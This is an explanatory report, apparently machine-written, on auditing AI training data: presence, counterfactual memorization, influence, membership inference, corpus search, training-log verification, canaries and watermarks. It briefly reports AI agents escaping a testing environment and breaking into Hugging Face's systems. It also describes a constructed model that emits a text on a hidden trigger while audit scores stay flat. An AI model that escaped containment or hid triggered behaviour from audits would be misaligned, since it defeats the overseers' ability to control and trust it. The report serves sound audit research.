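# Presence, memorization and influence: three questions for audits of AI training data

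## Three different claims about a piece of training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the words so far. It acquires this ability from a training corpus, a very large collection of text gathered mostly from the internet. In an audit of training data, an auditor tries to find out how one piece of that text relates to the finished model, often after the model has been trained and from outside the company that built it. A newspaper may want an audit because of copyright, and a private person may want one because the text contains their medical history. Safety researchers want to know whether a model learned a dangerous skill from certain documents, and whether a later attempt to remove that skill worked.

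An audit can support three claims about a text. Presence means that the text was in the corpus. Memorization means that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode that specific text closely enough for the model to favor or reproduce it. Behavioral influence means that the model would behave differently on some task if the developer had left the text out. People can easily mistake proof of one claim for proof of another. For example, a chatbot that recites a paragraph from a newspaper's website may have learned it from somebody else's copy, so the recitation doesn't prove that the developer trained on the newspaper's page.

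### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually came next, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. For example, if a news report opens with "VATICAN CITY" and the model gave "CITY" a probability of 0.99, the loss at that position is about 0.01. With a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. The loss on a whole article is usually the average over its tokens.

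Training pushes the loss down. The developer starts from random weights, splits the corpus into batches, and after each batch shifts the weights a little in the direction that makes the tokens of that batch more probable. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write one such step as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, Bₜ for the batch at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to the weights, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. They describe a single pass through the corpus as standard for recent models. An article that occurs once therefore contributes to one step out of a great many, and shares that step with the rest of its batch. It's not obvious that it should leave any trace at all, and yet models do sometimes recite whole passages.

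Developers train models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as a stage lasting weeks or months, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gains broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to improve it at a particular kind of work. (Another common stage, reinforcement learning, rewards some outputs and penalizes others.) Some researchers have fine-tuned capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. A single document can plausibly affect the model far more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so a claim about "the training data" should name the stage.

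### Presence

At least two websites carried, in almost the same words, an Associated Press report from Vatican City about a book in which the retired Pope Benedict XVI looks back on his time in office. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) had one copy among their training documents and the other among the documents they held back for testing.

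Presence is the claim that the first website's copy, x, is in the training set, D. The claim is about a collection of files, so it would stay true even if the developer deleted the model's weights.

The claim needs a rule for when two texts count as the same. One rule is byte-for-byte identity, but developers who check whether test questions leaked into training data mostly use looser rules based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or characters. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters and Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens. The second website's copy of the Vatican report counts as present under either of those rules, but not under byte-for-byte identity.

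### Memorization as an item's influence on itself

Memorization is a claim about the weights, and a low loss on the Vatican report doesn't establish it. The model may predict the report well because it trained on it, or because any decent model of English news would. To tell these apart, one has to compare the model with its counterfactual, the model that the same training process would have produced without the report.

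*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) turns this comparison into a definition of memorization for classifiers, which are models that assign a label to each example. An example's score is the probability that a model trained on the full dataset gives it its recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained on the dataset without that example. Suppose a dataset holds one photograph of a rare bird. If models trained with the photograph name the bird correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 10% of the time, the score is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

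Zhang and colleagues carried the definition over to language models, where it goes by the name of counterfactual memorization:

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S ]

S is a random subset of the corpus, A is the training procedure, and A(S) is the resulting model. M scores that model on x, and E is an average over many subsets and over the randomness of training. The first term is the average for models trained with x, and the second is the average for models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues set M to the share of tokens in x that the model's top guess gets right. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition nearly unchanged.

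Influence keeps the whole comparison and changes only what gets scored:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[ M(A(S), x′) | x ∈ S ] − E[ M(A(S), x′) | x ∉ S ]

Influence compares models that trained on x with models that did not, but scores them on another text x′. When x′ is x, the influence formula becomes the memorization formula, so mem(x) = infl(x ⇒ x). Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out the same identity for image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, and a survey, *SoK* (2023), formally defines memorization as self-influence.

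Measuring these quantities by removing one item at a time is impractical. Training is noisy, so each item would need many repeated runs, and Feldman and Zhang estimate that a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions. They instead train each model on a random subset of the data and, for every item, compare the models trained with it to those trained without it. Because each model can be reused in the comparison for every item, a few thousand runs yield scores for the entire dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models this way, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300.

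For the Vatican report they found a memorization score of 0.165. Models that had trained on it predicted 16.5 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that hadn't. On the second website's copy, which none of the models had trained on, having the first copy in training was worth 12.1 points. (These models went over their data 60 times, so the sizes shouldn't be read across to a large model that makes one pass.)

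Those 12.1 points are influence by the formula, but they are little evidence of influence on behavior in the ordinary sense, because x′ is nearly the same text as x. Behavioral influence becomes a separate claim when M measures something less similar to x, such as how the model answers a question about papal resignations or what tone it takes toward the Vatican. Influence can also be measured for a group of items, and the effect of removing the group need not equal the sum of its members' effects. If twenty reports carry the same fact, removing any one may change nothing, even though removing all twenty changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues saw the first of these results in templated documents, where many similar training texts split the influence between them.

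### Favoring a text and reciting it

A high memorization score doesn't mean that the model can recite the text. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a model with 1.3 billion weights on random selections of question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, and others belonged to sets of five that differed by a token or so. Including a unique record in training cut the loss on it by 1.41 on average. For records with near-duplicates, the average cut was only 0.495, because the model could still learn from the other versions when one was left out. But when given the question, the models came much closer to the recorded answer for records with near-duplicates. The average BLEU score, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.363 for these records and 0.070 for unique ones.

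Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that counterfactual memorization and extraction (getting a model to output a long stretch of its training data) put no limit on each other. The proof applies to scores computed from the probabilities a model assigns along the text, which covers nearly every score in practical use. The paper constructs one model that has memorized a text but does not output it, and another that outputs the text in full in response to a reserved trigger while every such score stays flat. Although the constructions are artificial, and the second requires a party who controls the training run, they show that neither measure can generally substitute for the other.

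Recitation doesn't establish presence either. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that each model could finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. For every one of these that the researchers traced, they found near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed. When they used a stricter filter, which deleted any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models still completed about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers therefore use "completion" for finishing a sequence, and reserve "extraction" for a completion that comes with proof that the sequence was in the training set.

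The Vatican report could therefore relate to a model in any of the following ways. The last column gives a similar case that has been measured.

| Relation to the model | What it would mean for the Vatican report | Measured case |
|---|---|---|
| Present but not memorized | The page is in D, but models trained without it predict it about as well | Formulaic articles on stock options had memorization scores of about 0.036 (Zhang and colleagues) |
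| Memorized but irrelevant to other behavior | D holds a garbled version of the page, which a model can predict only by training on it and which helps with nothing else | An all-capitals press release scored 0.65; above a score of about 0.4, the largest influence on any held-out text dropped markedly (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Influential but not reproducible | The page shifts what the model says about papal resignations, but no prompt brings back its sentences | 1,298 ImageNet test pictures each depended strongly on a single training picture, in classifiers that can output only labels (Feldman and Zhang) |
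| Absent yet reproducible | The first website's page is not in D, but another website's copy is | Up to 40% of deleted sequences were still completed after retraining (Liu and colleagues) |

The third row has the weakest match, because a classifier doesn't output pictures and so can't reproduce one, and because the labels of the training pictures in question were memorized. The example still shows that influence can be strong and traceable to one item in a system that can't reproduce its training pictures.

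### Tests and their error rates

Few auditors can train 400 models. They usually have one finished model and a score, such as its loss on the Vatican report, and must answer yes or no. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) posed the problem as deciding whether a record was in a model's training set, given the record and the ability to query the model. They called this membership inference, and the name is still used.

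Such a decision is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which the test has to rule out, is that the Vatican report was not in the training data. The auditor scores comparison articles known to be absent, perhaps because they appeared after training ended, and sets a threshold that only 1% of them pass. If the Vatican report also passes, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The 1% is the false-positive rate, which is how often the test gives a positive result for a text that was not in the training data.

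A test's false-positive rate is the share of absent articles that it wrongly flags as present, which can be much lower than the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose a newspaper tests 1,000 articles, of which 10 were in the corpus, with a test that detects half of the articles that were present and wrongly flags 1% of those that were absent. The test would flag about 5 articles correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

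Researchers often summarize a test with a single number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a random present article scores above a random absent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC can mislead when deciding whether to accuse somebody. A test that separates half of the present articles perfectly and does no better than guessing on the rest has an AUC of 0.75. A second test, whose scores follow a bell curve shifted slightly higher for all present articles, can have the same AUC. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first test catches about half of the present articles and the second fewer than one in ten.

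All of this depends on the comparison articles resembling the disputed one. If the report was not in the training data, the data may contain no trace of the story, or it may contain copies from other websites. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a threshold set for the first case does not guarantee a limit on false positives in the second, where the false-positive rate can in principle reach 100%.

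The null hypothesis for memorization is that the model would predict the report equally well if it had not trained on the report, and the null hypothesis for influence is that the behavior in question would be the same under that condition. Rejecting the null hypothesis for presence does not rule out either of these.

### What the auditor can get at

The auditor's access determines which of these nulls they can test. Each row of the table assumes that the auditor has only the materials listed there.

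| Access | Presence | Memorization | Behavioral influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, perhaps with token probabilities | A statistical guess | Can show that the model recites a text, but not which copy it came from | Shows the behavior but not its cause |
| Weights | Still a guess, from more exact scores | Gives the exact loss on any text, with no counterfactual model to compare | Shows the behavior in more detail, still without its cause |
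| Weights from earlier checkpoints, and a record of which batch came when | Settled for the recorded batches | An average for a batch | Timing, which is suggestive at best |
| The corpus | Settled, given a rule for sameness | Nothing alone; with outputs, can turn a completion into an extraction | Nothing alone; with weights, allows estimates |
| The corpus and the means to retrain | Settled | Measured directly | Measured directly |

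The estimates in the fourth row come from influence functions, formulas that approximate the effect of removing an item without retraining.

Auditors can partly avoid retraining by using checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Lesci and colleagues measure how much the model improves on a batch between a checkpoint from just before it trained on that batch and a later one. They then subtract its improvement on held-out text over the same interval, which estimates how much the model would have improved on the batch anyway. The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved equally on both sets of text. It measures memorization in one actual model, whereas the formula for mem(x) averages over many possible models, and the actual model is what matters in a dispute over a released product. However, individual articles vary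 too much for the subtraction to work on a single one, so the auditor learns how far the model memorized the batch containing the Vatican report, on average, but not how far it memorized the report itself.

Definitions of "white-box access" differ on whether it includes the training data, which is the distinction that matters most here. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define it as possession of the weights, the training data and the pipeline. They warn that in practice an auditor may have only some of these, such as the weights without the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as access to the weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". An auditor with white-box access in this second sense could inspect every weight and still have to guess whether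 the Vatican report was in the corpus.

Outsiders get little of this for the most advanced commercial models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access as often limited to sending queries, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no leading company appeared to have disclosed training data to outside evaluators beyond the lowest of the paper's access levels. Access has remained limited even after serious incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could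 not query the main model involved.

Goyal and colleagues also find that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They tested this on fairness, manipulation and lie detection, not on training data. For presence, more queries seem a poor substitute for access, because they make a score less noisy but don't reveal which website's copy produced it. Retraining would settle all three claims, but its cost limits even an auditor with full cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so training 400 of them to score one news article is impractical.

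## Proving presence from records and planted markers

An auditor can sometimes prove that a text was in the training data without estimating how the model would have behaved if it hadn't been. The developer's records can show whether the text was included, provided they are complete and accurate. Without such records, a publisher who planted a random marker in the text before releasing it can test the trained model for the marker, and knows in advance how often that test gives a false alarm.

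### Searching the corpus

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would be too slow, so search engines for training data sort the corpus first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the corpus, and the suffix array lists all positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. For the toy corpus "aabaca", the sorted suffixes are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with the phrase. It finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. The infini-gram index covers 5 trillion tokens, and on a corpus of 1.4 trillion it counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

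The index needs 3.5 times as much disk space as the tokenized text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 44% of the text's size with a compressed structure from genetics research, and indexed 46 terabytes of web text. Their searches are slower, taking up to 25 seconds to count the occurrences of a 1,000-character string.

Both engines look for exact strings. To catch near-copies, an auditor can cut a text into short overlapping pieces and count how many of them occur in the corpus. Xu and colleagues use pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word. They call a text clean if fewer than 20% of its pieces occur, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. The second website's copy of the Vatican report would easily count as dirty if the corpus held the first. But an editor who changed one word in every seven would leave hardly any run of 50 characters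 intact, and the rewritten report would count as clean. Renamed variables cause the same problem in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that each new name interrupts the match. A longer passage is reduced to short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

A single short match, of about eight tokens, is weak evidence that a particular document was in a corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues took documents held out of a corpus of 360 billion tokens, and removed from the corpus any document that overlapped heavily with them. At each position in the held-out documents, they then measured the longest run of preceding tokens that still occurred somewhere in the corpus. The average was about eight tokens, as long as the runs that Llama 3's developers looked for when they checked for leaked test questions.

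### From an output back to the corpus

A search can also start from something the model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a system for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of the training data. For one of these models that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace handles each answer in five steps:

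1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence or cutting a word in half.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, meaning those whose tokens are jointly the rarest in the corpus. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the paper's speed test, keeps 23 runs.
3. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
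4. It merges runs that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds. Each match proves that the displayed words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a mathematics contest problem and wrote out the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line appears in the data from the last stage of training, but a model that had learned the formula elsewhere would also write it.

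OLMoTrace doesn't show that a document caused an answer, because that would take a comparison with a model trained without the document. It selects documents that share wording with the answer, so it misses any that influenced the answer but are worded differently. The documents it does find may not have been needed to produce the answer. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained models without the exact copies of certain sequences, and the models could still complete many of them. A search of the original corpus would have found genuine matches for those sequences, even though the models didn't need the matching copies to complete them.

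### Collected, kept and trained on

What a match proves depends on which collection the auditor searched. Developers draw most of their text from much larger collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Xu and colleagues indexed three of its releases from early 2025. Finding the Vatican report in one of them would show that a crawler had collected the page and that any developer who used that release could have had it, but the developer may have removed the page as a duplicate, as low-quality text or for copyright reasons.

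Even a page that survived the filters may never have been used in training. Developers usually hold back some documents for testing, and a training run can end before it has used all of its data. One of the runs described below stopped just short of a single pass through its dataset, so some documents had no effect on the weights. Presence, in the sense used here, requires that the developer trained on the page. To establish that, an auditor needs a log of what went into each batch and a reason to trust the log.

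### Checking that the records are true

A developer could hide some of its training data by leaving it out of the corpus it gives a verifier. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how the verifier could catch this. The paper defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. In the paper's version, the developer hands over the dataset in training order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

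Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier picks a few segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier trains from the earlier checkpoint on the data listed for the segment and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Rounding differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts the segment if the gap is small relative to how far the weights moved during it.

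This alone would not stop a developer who works backwards. Such a developer could claim that the "random" starting weights happened to lie close to the finished model, or could invent data that steers the weights to the right place. Choi and colleagues prevent both by computing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, from the dataset itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

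The documents are d₁ to dₐ, and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The symbol ∘ means joining end to end. H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the file changes. If the developer later swaps one document for another, the seed changes, which changes the order of all the data. The saved checkpoints then no longer match the order that the false dataset implies.

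Retraining every segment would take too much computing, so the verifier also uses a less demanding test based on memorization. A model's loss on a text tends to be unusually low just after it has trained on that text. The verifier can therefore sample 1% of the listed documents and check that the drop comes at the right checkpoint. Together with the check on the data order, this takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. In trials on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, the test detected a transcript spliced from two runs and cases where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data listed for a segment.

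Choi and colleagues' method is much better at showing that the declared data was used than at showing that nothing else was, because the verifier can't measure the loss on an undeclared text. When they added 5% of undeclared code to one segment of a training run, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. Retraining that segment did reveal the addition, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. The run had 18, so a verifier who retrained two at random would find a single altered segment one time in nine. A large addition makes the weights move suspiciously far, so the verifier can see where to look, but a small one does not. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

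The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until training is under way. It requires the developer to show the verifier confidential data, weights and code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed, as a topic for future research, how to prove that a text was *not* used.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a proof of presence using software that runs alongside training. The software writes a signed record of every update, with fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after. Each record incorporates the previous one, so nobody can later change an entry without breaking the chain. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they happened as recorded. An auditor can then check whether a passage was in any recorded batch. In tests on models of up to 2 billion weights, the software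 slowed training by at most 19%.

The random checks limit what such an absence proves. If a developer slips undeclared text into k updates and the software repeats each update with probability 0.01, the chance that it repeats none of the altered ones is 0.99ᵏ. That chance is less than 1% for 500 altered updates but 99% for one, so a single hidden article would almost always go undetected. Liu and Sharma designed their tests around the larger amounts of text needed to poison a model. The fingerprints also match only identical text, so proving that the first website's Vatican report was absent would not rule out the second website's copy. The fast version runs the signing program on the developer's own machines, so its security depends on the assumption that the developer can't forge or alter that program.

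Two other proposals help distinguish what a log proves from what a recomputation proves. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) records the documents in each batch along with fingerprints of the weights. Anyone can check that the entries haven't changed since, but this doesn't show that the training ran as recorded. *SciCheck* (2026) adds a spot check to such a log. The person training the model commits to a set of checkpoints by publishing a fingerprint of them. A random number generated afterwards determines which training segments another party will repeat. The trainer can then delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of disk space.

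Cryptography could in principle replace both the spot checks and the sharing of secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning in which only a small add-on to the model changes. The developer commits to a list of permitted data, then proves for each update that the batch came from that list. Doing this for the full training of a large model still takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier. The paper's own method is faster because it doesn't prove the training. It proves that a model the developer has committed to has a certain loss on texts that the auditor picks afterwards. The auditor must still guess from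 the loss whether a text, such as the Vatican report, was in the training data.

A developer's training log can also be evidence about someone else's model. Developers usually shuffle their data, and a finished model assigns slightly higher probability to the texts it saw last. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a suspect model assigns to each text in a log, then tested whether it rises with the text's place in the shuffled order. In a model unconnected to the original run, the two would correlate only by chance. They tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from two open model families. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was around one in 100 million or lower. Such a result shows that the suspect model descends from the logged run,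 so its training data includes whatever the log truthfully records.

### The rank test

The shuffled order works as evidence because somebody made a random choice before training. A publisher can do the same by planting a canary, a random marker included only for this purpose. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows what a canary can prove.

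Suppose that before posting the Vatican report, the first website makes a list X of 1,000 random strings. It picks one of them, x, uniformly at random and puts it in the page's code, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. It keeps the other 999 private. Once a model comes out, the website measures the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If x is among the first k, the website concludes that the model was trained on x.

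To find the false-positive rate, suppose that the model did not train on x, and consider the model as fixed. Its losses put the 1,000 strings in some order, and at most k strings can hold the first k places. The website's draw had nothing to do with that order, so the chance that it landed on one of those k strings is at most k/1,000. This is true of every model that the developer might have ended up with, and therefore also on average over all of them:

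FPR = Pr[ rank(f, x, X) ≤ k | f did not train on x ] ≤ k/|X|

Here f is the model and |X| is the number of strings in the list. If only first place counts as proof, k is 1 and the false-positive rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If any of the first ten places counts, the rate is at most 1 in 100. The website's owner doesn't need to know anything about the developer's data or methods, and nobody has to train a second model. These limits hold even if the model ranks some random strings above others for unrelated reasons, because each string was equally likely to be drawn.

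The bound applies to a single test. If a newspaper plants a separate canary in each of 1,000 articles and tests each canary against 1,000 strings, it can expect about one to rank first by chance. Testing each canary against more strings lowers that number and requires only more queries.

### What the bound assumes

The draw has to be random, and a court or regulator has to be able to trust that it was. A website that chose its 999 alternatives after seeing the model's losses could make any string rank first. It would be sensible for the website to publish a fingerprint of the list and the draw in advance, much as *SciCheck* has people commit to their checkpoints.

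The other assumption is that, if the model didn't train on x, the choice of x had no effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with an imaginary history of Harry Potter. J. K. Rowling draws her hero's name at random from a list that also includes "Leo Osborne", and a developer later removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" in it than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The rank test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books. The same problem affects a proposal to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, since other sites may quote the published wording.

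A meaningless string hidden in a page's code is much less likely to spread this way, but it can if another site copies the whole page, code included. A successful test then proves that the marked version was in the training data, but may not prove that the developer took it from the original website. The Associated Press could help identify the source by giving each website that carries the Vatican report its own canary. That would distinguish the first website's copy from the second's, which the report's wording can't do.

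### How often a marker has to occur

The bound limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. A canary that appears once among trillions of training tokens may leave no measurable trace, so a poor rank is not evidence that the page was absent.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested this on a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They named their markers after the fictitious streets that mapmakers once added to maps to expose copying. They inserted each trap, a passage of machine-generated text, at random places in a public-domain book between one and 1,000 times. They then measured how well the model's loss on a passage, divided by another model's loss on the same passage, separated the traps from similar passages kept out of training. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

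| Length of trap | Once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest trap, repeated 1,000 times, did reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.748. Two existing methods for unmarked books scored 0.513 and 0.524 on the same model. Even 0.748 is modest by the standard of the rank test. It means that a planted trap beats about three-quarters of the alternatives, so it would on average rank around 250th in a list of 1,000.

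One such trap would rarely prove anything, but many together can. If a publisher marked 100 books, each with its own random trap, and the traps ranked 250th on average instead of around 500th, that average would be more than eight standard deviations from what chance would produce. This would prove that the model trained on the collection, but not that it trained on any particular book.

Larger models need fewer repetitions of a marker for it to be detectable. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add the same random string to many documents and compare the model's loss on it with its loss on other random strings, which is essentially the rank test. They found that a bigger training set makes the string harder to detect, but that this matters little if the model grows as well. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights,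 using hashes that were already in its training data because people had posted them on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

Repeated strings are easy for a developer to remove. Meeus and colleagues note that deleting duplicate documents would not remove their traps, but deleting duplicate passages would, though this takes a lot of computation on large datasets. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different copies, so that a search for exact duplicates misses them. Wei and colleagues also tried marking the text itself by replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Readers don't notice the change, but the model receives different tokens. When several publishers used this method at once, their markers weakened each other,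 which did not happen with random strings.

### Watermarked text

Lookalike letters interfere with search engines and can spoil a test set that other researchers want to use. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, randomise the wording instead. They have a language model rephrase each document several times, using a different secret key for each version. At every word, the key randomly divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the rephrasing model favours words from one half. The result reads normally but carries a statistical pattern called a watermark. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private, then later tests whether a model predicts the published versions better than the private ones. The test compares versions of the same document, so that differences in subject and difficulty cancel out.

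Rastogi and colleagues tried this on four sets of test questions. They added the published versions to a corpus of 6.7 billion tokens, then continued training a model with 1 billion weights on it. Each question occurred once in the corpus, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the text. For all four sets, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Ordinary membership inference on single questions did no better than guessing. Their method gave no false positives on a model that had never seen the questions, or on other questions watermarked with the same keys.

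A single appearance was enough because the test adds up faint preferences over a set of questions. As with the 100 marked books, it proves the presence of the set and not of any one question. The corpus was also more than 400 times smaller than the one in the copyright-trap experiment, which made detection easier. Because the published wording is meant to be read, other people may quote it, which brings back a mild form of the Harry Potter problem.

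Markers help only if somebody added them before the text was published. If a developer collected the Vatican report before the website added a canary, a canary added today can show only whether later models are trained on the new version of the page. The Stack Exchange hashes are a rare exception because they were random strings that happened to be in texts nobody had set out to mark. For nearly everything already online, an auditor who can't see the developer's records has to use ordinary membership inference, which has no comparable bound because nobody drew the text at random from a known list of alternatives.

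## Inferring presence from a model's outputs

The simplest form of membership inference uses only the model's loss L(x) on a text x. The auditor picks a threshold τ and concludes that x was in the training data if L(x) < τ.

This test mostly measures how predictable a text is, whether or not the model trained on it. One correction divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program, because predictable text also compresses well. Another, called Min-K%, ignores the easy tokens. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, define it as an average of log-probabilities:

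Min-K%(x) = (1/|T|) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in T

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and T is the set of the K% of positions where the model gave the actual token the lowest probability. K is often 20, so the score for a ten-token sentence would depend on its two least probable tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the score is the average of −4.6 and −6.9, or about −5.8. If training on the sentence raised them to 0.05 and 0.01, the score would rise to −3.8. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities.

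Min-K% also varies with the kind of text, because some texts contain many rare names and others contain none. To correct for this properly, the auditor needs the counterfactual model's loss on the same text.

### Reference models

LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack, estimates this by training other models. It works as follows:

1. The auditor trains many reference models in the same way as the audited model, each on a random half of a pool of texts.
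2. For the text x, the auditor measures the loss of every reference model and sorts the results into two groups, one from models that trained on x and one from models that didn't.
3. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group.
4. The auditor measures the audited model's loss on x, written φ, and checks which curve it fits better:

ℓₓ(φ) = log p(φ | x present) − log p(φ | x absent)

Suppose that the loss on the Vatican report averages 2.8 in reference models trained on it and 3.0 in those that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the audited model's loss is 2.85, ℓ is (0.15² − 0.05²)/(2 × 0.1²) = 1. That loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the report was present as if it was absent, which is weak evidence of presence.

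The difference between the two averages is what this report calls counterfactual memorization, measured in loss. LiRA relies on this difference to detect presence, so it can't detect a text that was in the training data but wasn't memorized.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test how well LiRA works on language models. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and each attack used 128 reference models. When the models made a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference, but repeated training raised the AUC for a model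 with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

LiRA's verdicts on individual texts were unstable. Its chance of detecting many of the texts that were present was close to one half, and training the model on the same data in a different order could flip the verdict. Half of the texts in the pool were present, but of the 1,000 that LiRA rated most likely to be present, 287 were absent. The researchers couldn't get the model to output any of the other 713 in a realistic number of attempts, so detecting a text's presence did not mean that the model could reproduce it.

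### One document in a real training run

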